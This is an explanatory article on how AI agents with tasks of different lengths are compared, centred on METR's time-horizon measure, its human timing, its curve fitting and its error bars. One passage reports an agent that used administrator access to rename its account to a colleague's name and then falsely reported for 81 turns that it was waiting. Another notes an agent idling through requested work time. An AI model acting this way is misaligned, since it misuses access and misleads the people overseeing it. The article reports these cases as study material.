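# Comparing AI agents whose tasks last minutes, days or weeks

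## Why success rates mislead when tasks differ in length

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by acting, checking the result and acting again. It combines a language model, which reads and writes text, with ordinary software called a scaffold or harness, which gives the model its task, runs the commands it writes, returns the output and keeps a record of progress. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the two together, so a test score measures the pair and can change when engineers replace only the harness. Some agents do jobs that a person would finish in a minute. Others write software that would take a person days, or manage a business or a trading account for weeks.

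Researchers compare agents by having each one attempt the same fixed collection of tasks, called a task suite. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, and it ends when the agent succeeds, fails or reaches a limit, usually on time or on the amount of text the model may process. An agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time, so testers do several runs per task. Task length means the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, however long the agent takes.

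The best-known work of this kind is *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and ran each agent about eight times on each task. One of the shortest, a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes just under an hour. One of the eight-hour tasks is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs about thirty times faster on graphics chips.

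A task's length depends on more than the total amount of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of measurements, counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

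### Passes, grades and money

A run can produce a pass or a fail, a graded score, or a sum of money gained or lost. Pass-or-fail results, such as whether a bug was fixed, are the easiest to handle. The success rate is the share of runs that pass.

Graded scores hold more information than passes and fails, but they are harder to combine. An agent that makes the trading tool twelve times faster has made progress, even though it missed the thirty-fold target. That speed-up can't be averaged with a 3% cut in another program's error rate, because the two have no common unit. Kwa and colleagues therefore converted grades into passes and fails by setting a threshold for each task at roughly human performance. For seven machine-learning tasks rated at eight hours each, the threshold was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. This makes the tasks comparable, but a run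 that just misses the threshold counts the same as one that produced nothing.

Profits are hard to compare across tasks of different lengths, even though money seems to provide the common unit that grades lack. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark (a standard test) built from 1,400 freelance software jobs, values each job at what a real client paid, more than $1 million in total. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending business. Profit, however, has no maximum, can be negative, and depends on how much capital the agent started with and how long it traded. To use invented figures, a gain of $200 is a 20% return on $1,000 in a week but a 0.2% return on $100,000 in a year. A respectable average profit can also hide a few bad runs. According to Wang and colleagues, every model in the vending business had some runs that went badly wrong because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got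 stuck in endless loops.

### Two agents that a success rate cannot rank

Differences in task length make success rates hard to compare, even when every task is scored only as a pass or a fail. Suppose agent A passes 90% of its ten-minute tasks and agent B passes 50% of its ten-hour tasks. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume both work at the pace of a skilled person.

| Measure (all figures invented) | Agent A, ten-minute tasks | Agent B, ten-hour tasks |
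|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 50% |
| Successes per hour worked | 5.4 | 0.05 |
| Human work completed per run, on average | 9 minutes | 5 hours |

A leads on the success rate. On successes per hour it leads by a factor of 108, but a factor of 60 comes from the tasks alone, because sixty ten-minute tasks fit into the time of one ten-hour task. B could close most of the gap tomorrow if someone gave it shorter work. Crediting each success with the human time it replaces turns the ranking round and puts B ahead by a factor of 33, and again the tasks are doing most of the work. (Real agents do not keep a human pace, which makes things worse. METR does not report how long its agents take, since the time varies greatly with the company that serves the model and with the setup.)

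The table doesn't show which agent is more capable because it omits A's success rate on ten-hour tasks and B's on ten-minute ones. Its figures are consistent with A passing 2% of the long tasks and B passing 98% of the short ones, which would make B plainly the more capable agent. They are also consistent with nobody ever having given A a long task, when it would have passed 70% of them, and in that case A may well be more capable.

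Real suites have the same problem in a milder form. Kwa and colleagues found that average success falls steadily as tasks get longer, and that the logarithm of the time a person needs accounts for about 80% of the variation in success between tasks. The most recent models in their study passed roughly half of the suite. But 66 of the 170 tasks take a person thirty seconds or less, and agents do far better on those than on the rest. Removing them would lower the average without any change in the agents, because a success rate depends on the mix of task lengths as well as on the agent's ability.

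Comparing agents on tasks of the same length removes one large source of confusion, but success rates also depend on the kind of work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. The breakdown in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) shows that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

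### Capability, usefulness and harm

Someone who asks whether agent A or agent B is "better" may want to know which is more capable, which is more useful for its cost, or which could do more harm. Task length affects each comparison differently.

An agent's usefulness depends on what people get back for what they put in, and much of what they put in is time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a person checks every result and redoes failed work from scratch. Before checking, A saves an average of nine minutes on each ten-minute job. Checking takes five minutes, so the net saving is four minutes, or 40% of the task length. B saves an average of five hours on each ten-hour job, and checking takes one hour, so its net saving is also 40%. If checking B's work instead takes four hours because the reviewer has to read unfamiliar code, its net saving falls to 10%, even though its success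 rate is unchanged. Computing costs are extra and can be large. Udinmwen puts spending on coding agents by the heaviest users among AI researchers at up to $23,000 a day.

Measuring an agent's usefulness therefore means counting costs and savings at each task length, at whatever success rate the job demands. A note published by METR, written by one of the 2025 paper's main authors, points out that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because a mistake is expensive or hard to spot. An agent that needs half as many human interventions may also fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes longer. A research group that wants to know how much an agent speeds it up has to measure the hours its people spend prompting, waiting and checking, which a success rate doesn't include. Ability and usefulness differ even among the most capable models. *How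 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of capabilities, on actual work from that research group, and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

A low success rate on long tasks can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. Kwa and colleagues give as examples of dangerous work the development of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and an AI system copying itself and adapting outside human control. These are long, complex projects, so a high pass rate on ten-minute tasks is weak evidence about them. But if each attempt at such a project succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A hypothetical agent that succeeds 5% of the time would be nearly useless as an employee, but it has a 92% chance of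 succeeding at least once in fifty attempts.

That formula probably overstates the danger, because attempts at the same task are not independent. METR looked at how one agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, where its overall success rate was near one half. It passed about a third of those tasks every time and failed about a third every time. The outcome varied from run to run only on the remaining third. Fifty more attempts at a task the agent always failed would probably add little to its chance of success. An attacker may also get caught after the first failure.

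Failed runs can also do damage, which a pass rate doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. A pass-or-fail table would record only a zero for this run, but an assessment of harm has to include the renamed account as well. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to cause lasting damage like this.

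Comparing capability requires the simplest adjustment, at least in principle. Testers can hold difficulty fixed by giving both agents tasks of the same length and comparing their success rates, or they can fix the success rate and compare how long a task each agent can complete at that rate.

### What a time horizon measures

METR measures an agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate. This rate, called the reliability level, is 50% unless another is given. METR fits a curve to the agent's passes and failures across tasks of many lengths, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses the reliability level. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best agents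 had reached about a human work week by November 2026.

By this definition, the invented agent B has a horizon of about ten hours, because it passes half of its ten-hour tasks. A's horizon is longer than ten minutes, but a 90% pass rate on short tasks doesn't show how much longer. Measuring it would require testing A on longer tasks until its pass rate falls to about half.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, suggests that horizon length may add little information beyond accuracy on the benchmark. This seems close to right for agents that have all been tested on the same suite, since the one that passes more tasks will usually have the longer horizon too. The horizon is more useful when the suites differ, as they do for A and B, or when the models are so far apart in ability that no single set of tasks of similar difficulty can separate them all. It also requires human times for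 the tasks, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, found only a small set of benchmarks that report them directly.

A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human two hours. The most common mistake is to think it means the agent can work alone for two hours, a reading METR rejects on its own page. The horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can manage, just as "a ten-year-old's reading level" describes a book's difficulty without indicating how long anyone will spend on it. A later METR note describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour, meaning work done one step after another, that an agent can replace at a 50% success rate.

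An agent's working time can be much shorter or much longer than its horizon. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up in stages, and partly because they have less to look up. But Vending-Bench runs go past 20 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), although each decision is simple. Repeated failures can also stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, as Wang and colleagues note, so a long run may be a sign that the agent is stuck.

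Working for a set time is a separate skill. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses 222 tasks to test whether agents can work for a duration that the user requests. OpenAI's Astra kept to the requested time, but Anthropic's Fable did not. Astra didn't always work for the whole time, however. In 14 of 158 reviewed runs, it appeared to finish the job and then slept.

The horizon is also only a rough measure of difficulty, because a task's difficulty for an AI does not rise steadily with the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans thirty minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold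 gains.

The conversion also changes with the kind of work. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary computer programs, agents found 76% of the tasks that were hard for people hard, and 44% of the tasks that were easy for people. The mismatch on easy tasks arose largely because agents struggle to see and handle what is on the screen. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks.

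## Choosing how to measure the length of a task

A time horizon is only as reliable as the task lengths used to calculate it. METR uses the time a skilled person needs, but a tester could instead use the calendar time a human team would need, or the clock time, steps, tokens or dollars the agent uses. The agent-based measures are easy to record, but they describe one agent's attempt rather than the task itself, so they change whenever the agent does.

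### Clock time, steps and spending

Clock time matters to anyone waiting for a result, but it is a poor measure of a task's length because it also depends on the agent and the hardware. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave three agents the same 222 tasks with no time limit, the median run took 13 minutes for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 10 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 6 for its GPT-5.6 Sol. All three times would fall if the companies serving the models used faster hardware. The agents also couldn't reliably predict their own running times, and their forecasts were off by a typical factor of 2.6 to 3.8.

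An agent can also use more time without getting more done, and clock time doesn't separate this from useful work. When asked to spend 16 times longer on the same task, Astra ran about 12 times longer, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. The score stayed the same on nearly two thirds of the tasks and rose on about a quarter. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one science question, Fable reached its answer after about 20 seconds and spent the rest of the time checking the clock. Extra time does help with some tasks. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to spend 15 minutes and 100% when asked to spend an hour.

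Steps are the separate actions an agent takes, such as running a command or clicking a button. Their number doesn't depend on hardware speed, and it helps compare an agent with a person on the same job. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) divides the number of steps in an agent's successful run by the number taken by people who already know the task. It then counts the successes that stay within one, two or three times the human figure, which separates efficient agents from those that succeed by trial and error. Tasks that take people longer also tend to take agents more steps, but the relationship is loose. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on 21% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, and on none of those that take over two hours. But they averaged 301 to 450 steps on 19% of the under-half-hour tasks.

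Counting steps is a problem because a step has no fixed size. Kwa and colleagues ran most of their models in a scaffold that executes one command each time the model writes one. For OpenAI's o1 they used a different scaffold, in which the model writes a plan, proposes six possible commands and scores each one twice before the scaffold runs the winner. Both processes count as one action. The number of steps also depends on how a model works. GPT-4o sometimes wrote a script by issuing a separate command for every line, on a task where o1-preview edited the file directly.

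Tokens and dollars measure the resources a run consumes, which matters to whoever is paying for the agent, but they are poor measures of the task itself. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran 666 trials in which each agent had to work for a requested time. At list prices, these cost about $3,000 for Sol, $9,000 for Fable and $12,000 for Astra. The tasks and requests were identical, so the fourfold gap reflects prices and working habits. Spending also rises when an agent gets stuck. The price a client pays for the finished job, which is separate from the cost of the run, is also a doubtful guide to length. METR points out that in SWE-Lancer this price did not correlate with a model's success rate, though the METR researcher who raised this does not know why.

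Human time avoids these problems because testers can fix it before running any agent and use the same figure for all of them. Its main drawback is that it is expensive to measure. *BRIDGE* (2026) argues that researchers cannot repeat human studies as fast as new benchmarks appear. It therefore infers each task's difficulty from how models perform, calibrates these difficulties against known human times for some tasks, and predicts human times for the rest. This saves money, but a length inferred from models' results is no longer independent evidence about models. If models do unusually badly on a task that takes a person minutes, the method will overestimate the task's length.

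### How METR times people

METR's 2025 study used more than 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. For 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST, ranging from one minute to 30 hours, METR hired contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or computer security. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. METR paid bonuses for completing a task and for completing it faster than other contractors.

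METR's own employees did the 66 shortest tasks, using a separate web app. The contractors' setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds, which is longer than a two-second task itself, so the app started the timer after employees had read the general instructions and stopped it when they answered. The remaining large tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems. METR gave people eight hours on each problem and asked for the best score they could get, so it counts each as an eight-hour task.

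When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which means multiplying *n* times together and taking the *n*th root. If three people took one, two and eight hours, for example, the geometric mean would be the cube root of 16, or about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average would be about 3.7. The geometric mean gives one slow person less influence. It also suits the data, because people take twice the typical time about as often as they take half of it. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts models' performance better than the ordinary average does. Switching to the ordinary average would increase the figures by about 25%, according to METR. The calculation leaves out failed attempts, which tends to make tasks look shorter than they are.

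The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's contractors start with little or no knowledge of the project, and METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. To measure the difference, Kwa and colleagues took a few real bugs and change requests from one of METR's own code repositories and timed both the repository's maintainers and outside contractors on them. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

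Agents did worse on these jobs than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict. One job was to write simple comments in ten Python files. It took maintainers under five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half, and the agents failed it in all 30 runs. The comparison covers only four timed jobs, too few to give a conversion rate for other work. Still, it suggests that an agent with a two-hour horizon can take over much less than two hours of work from an employee who knows the code well.

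Short tasks have a different problem, which is that people spend part of the measured time on things unrelated to the task's difficulty. METR reviewed 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Some tasks have no measured human time. In the 2025 study, METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves, partly from informal test runs and from similar tasks that people had completed. Measured times are missing much more often for long tasks. METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 are rated at eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old suite. Only 5 of the 31 have measured human times, compared with 6 of the 14. Part of the reason is that METR paid contractors for at most eight hours on a task, which makes it very hard to time a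 20-hour task. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a critique by someone who wrote one of the tasks, objects that people could drop tasks when they were making no progress, and that most had to stop at about eight hours.

### How far off the lengths may be

In March 2026, METR estimated the size of the errors. It assumed that each person's time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and estimated the factor's typical size from tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length, so if one person finishes a task in eight hours, its true length could easily be three hours or 24. METR also checked researchers' estimates against tasks that people later completed, and 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four. If a researcher estimates a task at eight hours, its true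 length could easily be two hours or 32.

Timing more people makes the measured length more accurate. On METR's figures for the noise, the geometric mean of three attempts would be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time. But the lengths of the longest tasks are mostly estimates, and the factor of four may be too optimistic for them. METR could check an estimate only if somebody had completed the task, and people fail more than half of their attempts at many of the longest tasks.

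Most of the longest ratings are probably overestimates, because a task is more likely to appear among the longest if its rating is too high. An agent that passes those tasks gets credit for completing longer tasks than it did. When METR treated every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, the horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%. METR also added extra noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. That method suggests a reduction of about 30% for the best models of the time, though the plausible range runs from no reduction to 60%. Comparisons between two agents on the same suite are somewhat more reliable, because both agents face the same misjudged tasks.

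### Equal time and equal money

Anyone comparing an agent directly with a person has to decide whether to give them the same number of hours or the same amount of money, and the choice may change which one wins. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour and an agent $10. The agent makes quick progress and then levels off, while the expert starts slowly and keeps improving. The expert may win if both get the same number of hours but lose if both get the same budget, which buys the agent ten times as many hours.

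| Budget (all figures invented) | Expert's score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours each | 20 | 40 |
| 8 hours each | 60 | 50 |
| $800 each | 60, from 8 hours | 70, from the best of ten 8-hour runs |

The expert wins when both get eight hours, but the agent wins when both get $800, because that buys the agent ten tries. If the agent cost $400 an hour, $800 would buy only two hours of its work, and the expert would win by 60 to 40. A comparison at equal budgets goes out of date whenever prices change.

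The ten tries are useful only if someone can tell which one is best. Automatic scoring makes this easy, but without it a person has to read them. METR's maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to judge each solution to the jobs in their repository. At that rate, judging ten solutions would take 35 minutes, seven times as long as a maintainer needed to fix the five-minute bug.

RE-Bench produced a reversal of this kind with real agents and experts. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. With eight hours, leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 ranked between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast interview with a METR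 researcher. Running an agent several times and keeping the best result raised its rank, but not to the level of the top experts. People probably spend much of the first two hours getting to know an unfamiliar problem, which would help explain the agents' early lead.

The best models have since improved greatly on these tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives pass rates calculated from METR's records, where a run passes if it reaches the average human score after about eight hours. OpenAI's o1 passed 7% of its runs, o3 19% and GPT-5 38%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62%, and its successor, Opus 4.6, passed 97%. Progress has been uneven between companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which METR added to its results on the same day as Opus 4.6, passed only 25%.

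The 2024 result for eight hours no longer holds for the best agents. The standard they now meet may be slightly too high, because the people who set it could use AI tools. But a pass rate measured against eight hours of human work cannot show whether experts given 32 hours would still win.

Opus 4.6's score also shows how much a few tasks can matter. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 had always failed, and on two others the pass rate rose from 25% to 86% and 100%. Descriptions and solutions for these tasks are public, so they might have been in the model's training data. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR thinks the model is just unusually good at optimisation problems. Even so, leaving out all the public tasks in the suite cuts the model's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7,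 almost entirely because of RE-Bench.

### Projects that last for months

More careful timing would not settle how long a months-long project is. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task because many people could share the work. The same reasoning applies to looking for a few facts in ten million words of text. Cotra (2026) argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that most very long projects can be at least partly shared out in this way.

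Cotra, who works at METR, starts with a one-hour job such as finding out why a test fails. Dividing it among several people would be impractical, because each step depends on all the earlier ones. Building a simple browser game in eight hours involves distinct parts, but they are hard to separate, since whoever writes the rules of the game needs to know how the graphics work. A month-long project can be split up, and it often goes better with a design document and a list of separate jobs. Work that would take one person years nearly always has milestones and a team. Very few year-long tasks are therefore indivisible in the way that an hour of fixing a bug can be. Cotra allows one possible exception, a mathematician who spends a year on a single hard conjecture.

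If this were completely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size. Some would manage the work, others would do the pieces, and written records would make up for no agent remembering the whole project. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a large project benefit from understanding how it fits together, and much of that understanding never gets into the written list of jobs. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months.

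She expects the approach to work surprisingly well for many software projects. Agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they can do far more documentation and tracking than a human team would. By March 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, and both jobs had unusually precise specifications, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary projects.

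A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large human team would need. Suppose two projects would each take one person 1,000 hours, or about six months. The first is an online shop that needs 40 hours of planning, then 23 separate pieces of 40 hours each, then 40 hours to fit them together. A team of 23 could finish it in 120 working hours, or three weeks. The second is fixing a fault in a complicated system where every fix exposes another problem, so a team would be no faster than one person. Measured by team time, the second project is more than eight times as long as the first. If planning the shop took two months, as Cotra fears it might for a project of this size, no team of any size could finish sooner than that.

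Measuring by team time gives the same answer as METR's method on the thousand maths problems. The choice has made little practical difference so far because, as Cotra notes, solo time and team time have been very similar on METR's suite, where tasks range from one second to about 20 hours. The two measures could diverge quickly as agents take on projects that last weeks. If difficulty depends on team time, a modest improvement in an agent could add hundreds of hours to its time horizon as measured in solo time.

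Team time would also be hard to measure. It depends on how large and how well run the team is, and METR would have to hire whole teams, though it has timed even individuals on only five of its longest tasks. Team time also doesn't show the total labour, which a company deciding whether to use agents would want to know. The online shop still needs 1,000 hours of paid work even if it is ready in three weeks. Team time is probably the better guide to difficulty, while solo time is probably the better guide to how much labour an agent could save.

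Neither measure is well suited to work that involves other people. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs that last for months require collaboration. A three-year horizon might mean that an agent can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR says there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involves going back and forth with a person.

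## Computing a time horizon from passes and failures

Once every task has a length, a tester can turn hundreds of passes and failures into a single horizon by fitting a smooth, falling curve to all the results and finding the length at which it crosses 50%. Reading that length directly from the raw success rates rarely works, because each band of lengths holds only a few tasks and some of them happen to be unusually hard. For example, an agent might pass 70% of its runs on one-hour tasks, 40% on two-hour tasks and 55% on four-hour tasks (invented figures), so that its success rate falls below 50% and then rises above it again.

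### The logistic curve

Kwa and colleagues use logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It gives an agent's chance of success on a task as

success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

where *t* is the task length, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are natural logarithms. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The tester knows *t* in advance and estimates *h* and β separately for each agent. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the expression inside σ is zero, and σ(0) is one half.

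The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equal (*h*/*t*)^β. With a slope of 1, a task twice as long as the horizon has odds of 1 to 2, or a 33% chance of success. With a slope of 0.6, the chance is 40%. For any given slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds by the same proportion, whether the task grows from two seconds to four or from ten hours to twenty. AI agents need not follow this pattern, and most of the problems with time horizons come from assuming that they do.

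To fit the curve, a computer searches for the values of *h* and β that make the observed results most probable. Each failed run adds a penalty to a candidate curve, and the penalty is larger if the curve gave the task a higher probability of success. On the usual logarithmic scale, the penalty for a failure is 0.7 if the curve gave the task a 50% chance of success and 6.9 if it gave 99.9%. The search therefore avoids curves that overestimate the chance of success on easy tasks, even if this means a worse fit elsewhere.

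METR also gives some results more weight than others. Its suite of 228 tasks contains about 80 families of similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes. An agent that can make a small crossword can probably make a larger one, so twenty results from one family give less information than twenty from different families. METR therefore weights each task by 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The square root is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. METR found that dropping the weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

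### How wide the error bars are

An agent's horizon depends partly on which tasks METR happened to include. METR estimates this effect with a bootstrap, which builds new data sets by drawing at random from the real one. The program draws task families, then tasks within each chosen family, then runs within each chosen task. At each stage, an item can be drawn more than once or not at all. The program then recomputes the weights and fits a new curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% confidence interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the resulting horizons.

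These intervals are wide and have become wider. In January 2026, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR researcher who quoted these figures had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, Cotra gives about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. The upper end is so high because the suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours, which leaves almost no data to constrain the curve beyond that point. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update adds much longer tasks.

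As with misjudged task lengths, part of this error cancels out in comparisons between agents, because a sample of tasks that happens to be hard lowers every agent's horizon. Even so, METR thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% longer than the previous best.

The intervals also leave out some sources of error. They treat task lengths as exact, although these are based on noisy human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. The intervals also assume that the curve has the right shape.

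### Reading off 80% and 99%

The same curve gives a horizon at any reliability level *p*. Setting the predicted success equal to *p* and taking the logarithm of the odds gives

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β log(*h*/*t*)

Dividing by β, removing the logarithms and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has *h* = 12 hours and β = 0.6, close to METR's values for Opus 4.6. For the 80% horizon, 1/*p* − 1 is 0.25. Raised to the power 1/0.6, that becomes 0.099, and 0.099 × 12 hours is about 1.2 hours. For the 99% horizon, 1/*p* − 1 is 1/99. Raised to the same power, that becomes 0.00047, and 0.00047 × 12 hours is about 20 seconds.

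METR got the last figure by extending the curve a long way from the region that determines *h*, not by counting failures on 20-second tasks. Small changes in the slope change the figure a great deal, so it is weak evidence that an agent with an even chance of completing a day and a half of work can't be trusted with anything longer than half a minute.

| Slope β (illustrative values) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
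|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 hours | 45 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 0.6 | 12 hours | 71 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 0.7 | 12 hours | 99 minutes | 61 seconds |

The data near the 99% point are also poor. METR's shortest tasks are single-step questions that take a person up to thirty seconds, and most of the rest take more than four minutes, so there is little data in between. On the single-step questions, several models from 2024 and 2025 had average success rates that round to 100%. The curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit high and low success rates separately. METR points out that an agent can get better at tasks it passes 20% of the time and end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the extra successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve.

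METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, more than its whole current suite contains. A small set of tasks can make an agent look more reliable than it is. With one run on each of 30 tasks, an agent whose true success rate is 95% would pass all of them about one time in five. With 300 tasks, it would fail about 15, while a 99% agent would fail about three. The tasks have to be varied because a narrow set could miss the kind of job the agent fails at in real use.

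The tasks also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them are broken or unfairly scored, no agent can score above 98%, and every agent's estimated 99% horizon is zero. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow much the same trend as those at 50% and 80%, since those two trends are very similar. This similarity is fairly weak evidence, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve.

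### One model, several horizons

A model's time horizon can depend heavily on results that seem unrelated to it. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every run on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a pass. This made the record strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

This happened because Opus 4.6, like other models, occasionally fails tasks that should be very easy. A steep curve would give those tasks a near-certain chance of success and incur a large penalty for each failure, so the best fit is a shallow curve. A shallow curve is also higher for long tasks, where there are few results to lower it, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without the short failures, the curve can be steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon and nearly doubles the 80% horizon to more than two hours.

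Failures on long tasks can distort a horizon in the opposite direction. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of its tasks of one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. It failed every task of two to four hours, which lowered the curve at all other task lengths.

The choice of tasks affects the time horizon at least as much as the choice of curve. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's falls by more, to about 7 hours.

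| Calculation for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12 hours | about 1.2 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours | over 2 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8.4 hours | about 1.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | about 50 minutes |

(Most of the approximate figures are METR's results with a correction for noisy task lengths removed.) All four 50% horizons lie within the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so they are all consistent with the published estimate. But someone who quotes "12 hours" without the interval is giving the highest of four defensible estimates.

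Until 3 March 2026, METR's code made every curve slightly too shallow because it penalised steep slopes with a term that grows with β². Statisticians use penalties of this kind, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise. Here the penalty lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 is the corrected figure.

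METR then tried about a dozen other ways of relating success to length. One caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, to allow for careless slips on trivial tasks. Some use curves that approach 100% more slowly, and others replace the curve with average success rates for tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Most methods lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%, and many raised the 80% horizons, by up to 100%.

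METR used cross-validation to find out which curve predicts best. It left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to a model's remaining results, and compared the curve's predictions with the model's results on the omitted family. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all the models had the lowest error on both measures. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. The old penalty had pulled every slope towards zero, but pulling them towards their common average would have been more useful.

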